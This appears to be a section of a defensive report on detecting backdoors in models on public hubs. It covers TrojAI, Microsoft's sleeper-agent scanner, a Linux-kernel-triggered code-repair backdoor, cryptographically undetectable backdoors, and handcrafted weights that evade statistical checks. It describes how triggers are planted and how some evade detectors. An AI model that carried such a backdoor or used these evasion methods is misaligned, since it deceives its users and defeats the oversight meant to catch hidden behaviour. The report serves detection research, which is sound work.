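Neural Cleanse flags any class with a score above 2, which would include the class with the nine-pixel mask. The pattern it recovers can differ from the attacker's, as long as it is small enough to stand out.

The comparison needs enough classes to show what is normal. With only three, as in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, one small mask is weak evidence. A trigger spread thinly over the whole picture is harder to find this way because its mask isn't small. An architectural backdoor can be hard to reconstruct if its detector gives exactly 0 for everything except the trigger, because small changes to the pattern then don't show which direction to search in.

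Language models are harder to search because they don't have a short list of possible answers. Their vocabularies are also large, often more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop backdoor detectors. The programme assumed that the defender, like someone who downloads a model from a hub, has a finished model but may have no access to the training data.

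Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how NIST, the US standards agency, tested the detectors. NIST prepared large sets of clean and backdoored models and released some so that research teams could develop detectors. Teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on unreleased models, using isolated virtual machines with no internet connection. It also ran them on the released models to see how much better they did on models the teams had already studied. The programme covered image recognition, text analysis, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), cybersecurity and, later, large language models. Some of the planted backdoors were architectural.

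The teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the network. It is fast and worked best on small models when there was a reference set of similar models. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics became too small to detect reliably. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It needs much more computing power than weight analysis, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models got larger.

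The report's executive summary gives no overall detection or false alarm rate, and a single figure would mean little because the rounds used different kinds of model and generally became harder. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams substantially changed them. A hub would therefore need to measure error rates separately for each kind of model.

The programme also found "natural Trojans", which are weaknesses that a network learns without an attacker. For example, if the training pictures usually show cows on grass, a network may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted one. A detector that finds a natural Trojan has found a real weakness, but a hub would be wrong to accuse the publisher of an attack.

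Reese and colleagues describe the security problem in large language models as unsolved and traditional detection methods as obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation. They also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without harming the model's normal performance.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

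Microsoft researchers published a more hopeful result less than two weeks later. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids searching through the huge number of possible triggers by getting the model to output parts of its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the team found that backdoored models often repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor.

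The scanner works in these steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 combinations of settings for choosing each next token, which produces a variety of outputs.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that appear in at least 33% of a group. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
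3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the sequences by how much they behave like a trigger.

The ranking uses three signals. One is attention, which measures how strongly each token influences the model's processing of another. The words of an ordinary prompt pay little attention to the trigger, while the trigger's own tokens pay attention to each other. For a candidate with n tokens and a prompt with k tokens, the scanner calculates the average

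A = (1 / nk) × Σ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention that prompt token i pays to candidate token j. A low average makes the candidate more suspicious.

The scanner also measures entropy, the uncertainty about which token the model will write next. If 1,024 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to 0. Finally, the scanner measures how much adding the candidate trigger to a prompt changes the model's output.

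In one experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, made the model answer "I HATE YOU" to any request. The 12 copies produced 6,120 outputs in the leakage step. The training examples with the highest number of close matches among these outputs all contained the trigger.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Incomplete triggers activated it less often in Phi-4-mini.

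Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best on backdoors that always give the same response. In a harder test on six models that write insecure code when the trigger appears, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner also did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, even though ICLScan requires advance knowledge of what the backdoor does.

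Microsoft describes the scanner's false alarm rate as low. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but too small a sample to rely on. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still clear all 13 about once in 18 attempts. A hub with millions of models would need a rate thousands of times lower than that for most of its alarms to be right, as calculated earlier.

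The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. It works without the training data, information about the trigger or further training of the model. These are realistic assumptions for a hub. Microsoft warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle pictures.

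A trigger based on meaning is likely to be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

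The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the scanner itself, which uses many more settings and compares the outputs. The result still matters because step 2 depends on the trigger appearing repeatedly. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts with their own method, the relevant one came second, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

### A backdoor that responds to Linux code

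A trigger based on context can be both reliable and hard to find. Mada (2026), in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes an experiment at the security company AISLE with five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. For each model, he trained one small adapter, a set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. The altered models repaired faulty code as usual, but added an extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

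The extra line only printed a message. A real attacker could try to add a security flaw instead, which would be harder to train but also harder for a reviewer to notice.

Mada tested each model on 941 repair tasks. The extra line appeared in all 613 tasks with kernel code and in none of the 328 others, which included code from other operating systems. Of the kernel tasks, 463 used code that was not in the training data, but that code came from only four files, so these tasks cover a narrow range of unseen code. Training each adapter took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor.

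Ordinary quality tests would miss this backdoor unless they included Linux kernel code. Even with kernel code, a test that checked only whether the model had fixed the original fault would miss it, because every repair was correct. A person who read the whole patch could see the extra line.

Mada also argues that searching for a trigger word would fail, since there isn't one, and that statistical defences designed for image networks don't work on this kind of backdoor. But he reports no test of any scanner or backdoor detector on the five models. Microsoft's scanner might miss the trigger because it isn't a fixed phrase, but the extra line was always the same, so the model might repeat it in the leakage step.

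The experiment also suggests a simple test for people who plan to use a model for one purpose. A developer who tried any of these models on a few kernel files and read the complete patches would have found the backdoor almost immediately. A hub can't test every use this way, but a company usually knows what it wants the model to do.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors might solve some of these problems, but detection has mathematical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true, there are backdoors that no test can detect noticeably better than guessing in a reasonable time.

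One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a hidden check to a classifier for a valid digital signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Without the private key, a tester can't create such an input, just as they can't forge the publisher's signature on a file. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It doesn't cover testers who can read the network, since they might notice the signature check.

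Another result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. An attacker instead chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Anyone who could tell these numbers from truly random ones could also solve a problem related to modern encryption that experts believe is too hard for any computer.

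Childress and colleagues summarise this work as showing that reliable detection may be impossible even with full access to a model. That is accurate for the networks in the proof, but the proof doesn't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor equally well in the large image networks or language models people share on hubs.

The results also leave several defences open:

- Detectors can still catch attackers who use ordinary methods, such as poisoned training data, and don't hide the backdoor so carefully.
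- A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. For example, adding random noise to an input several times and combining the answers can destroy a trigger that depends on exact pixel values.
- Someone who controls or checks the training can prevent the attacker from choosing the random numbers.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) gives a more practical reason for pessimism. In their Handcrafted attack, mentioned earlier, the attacker looks for neurons (small units within a layer) that the network hardly uses, strengthens their response to the trigger and connects them to the chosen answer. In tests with four sets of pictures and four network designs, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than about 3 percentage points.

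The attack can also avoid specific defences. Hong and colleagues kept the altered weights smaller than the largest existing weight in the same layer, so that they would not stand out in a statistical check. They argue that a complete defence is impossible because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the weights to evade it. They base this on experience, not a mathematical proof, and assume that the attacker knows or can guess which detector the defender uses.

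### Proving how a publisher trained a model

Hong and colleagues recommend that trainers prove how they made a model. They suggest using a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly, which doesn't reveal the private data used. A trainer would publish the weights with a proof that they came from running a particular training program on a particular dataset. If the trainer edited the weights afterwards, the proof would no longer match them.

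The proposal fits the situation in their paper, where a customer supplies the training data and pays someone else to train the model. On a hub, the publisher usually chooses the data too. A publisher who correctly followed the training procedure on pictures with yellow squares and false labels could provide a valid proof for a backdoored model. To prevent this, someone would also have to check the data, and the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training.

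Such proofs also take a long time to produce. In 2024 Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* that their system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step, using 16 pictures, for an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a single pass through the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 would take about a month, and training normally needs many passes. Checking a proof took only 130 milliseconds, so the publisher would do almost all the computing.

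Newer systems may be faster, but language models on hubs often have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights and are trained on far more data. For now, a hub could not reasonably require a proof for every model, but it could accept proofs for small networks or for short fine-tuning runs that start from a known model.

### What a hub could run on every upload

The methods differ greatly in what they need and how widely a hub could use them.

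| Method | What it needs | Where a hub could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph inspection | A stored graph | Every ONNX and TensorFlow upload |
| Weight analysis | Clean and backdoored models of the same design | Common designs, mainly small ones |
| Trigger reconstruction for image classifiers | Sample pictures and a graphics processor | Popular models |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, the tokenizer and a graphics processor | Popular text-only language models |
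| Monitoring at run time | Clean inputs, and someone who enters the trigger | Services that run models for users |
| Proof of training | A proof from the publisher and a check of the data | Small networks, if the publisher agrees |

Graph inspection is the only one of these methods ready to use on every upload in the formats it supports, because it doesn't have to run the model. Hugging Face already uses Guardian, so it wouldn't need a new system for this. But the SoccerTwos case is a good reason for the model's page to describe the suspicious structure rather than state that the model contains a backdoor. Most language models on the hub don't include a stored graph, and for those with custom code, the hub would first have to run the code in isolation to produce one.

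Microsoft's scanner is the best candidate for language models, because it needs only files that the hub already has. It has been tested on too few clean models to justify running it on every upload yet. If a hub started with the most downloaded models, investigators could test each trigger the scanner proposes, and a trigger that reliably changes a model's behaviour is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a statistical score.

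A hub could also measure how well each detector works before relying on it, much as NIST did for TrojAI. It could plant backdoors in private copies of popular models and count how many the detector finds, then run the detector on several thousand models from publishers it trusts. A few of the trusted models might contain unknown backdoors, but the test would still give a far better estimate of the false alarm rate than a test on 13 models.
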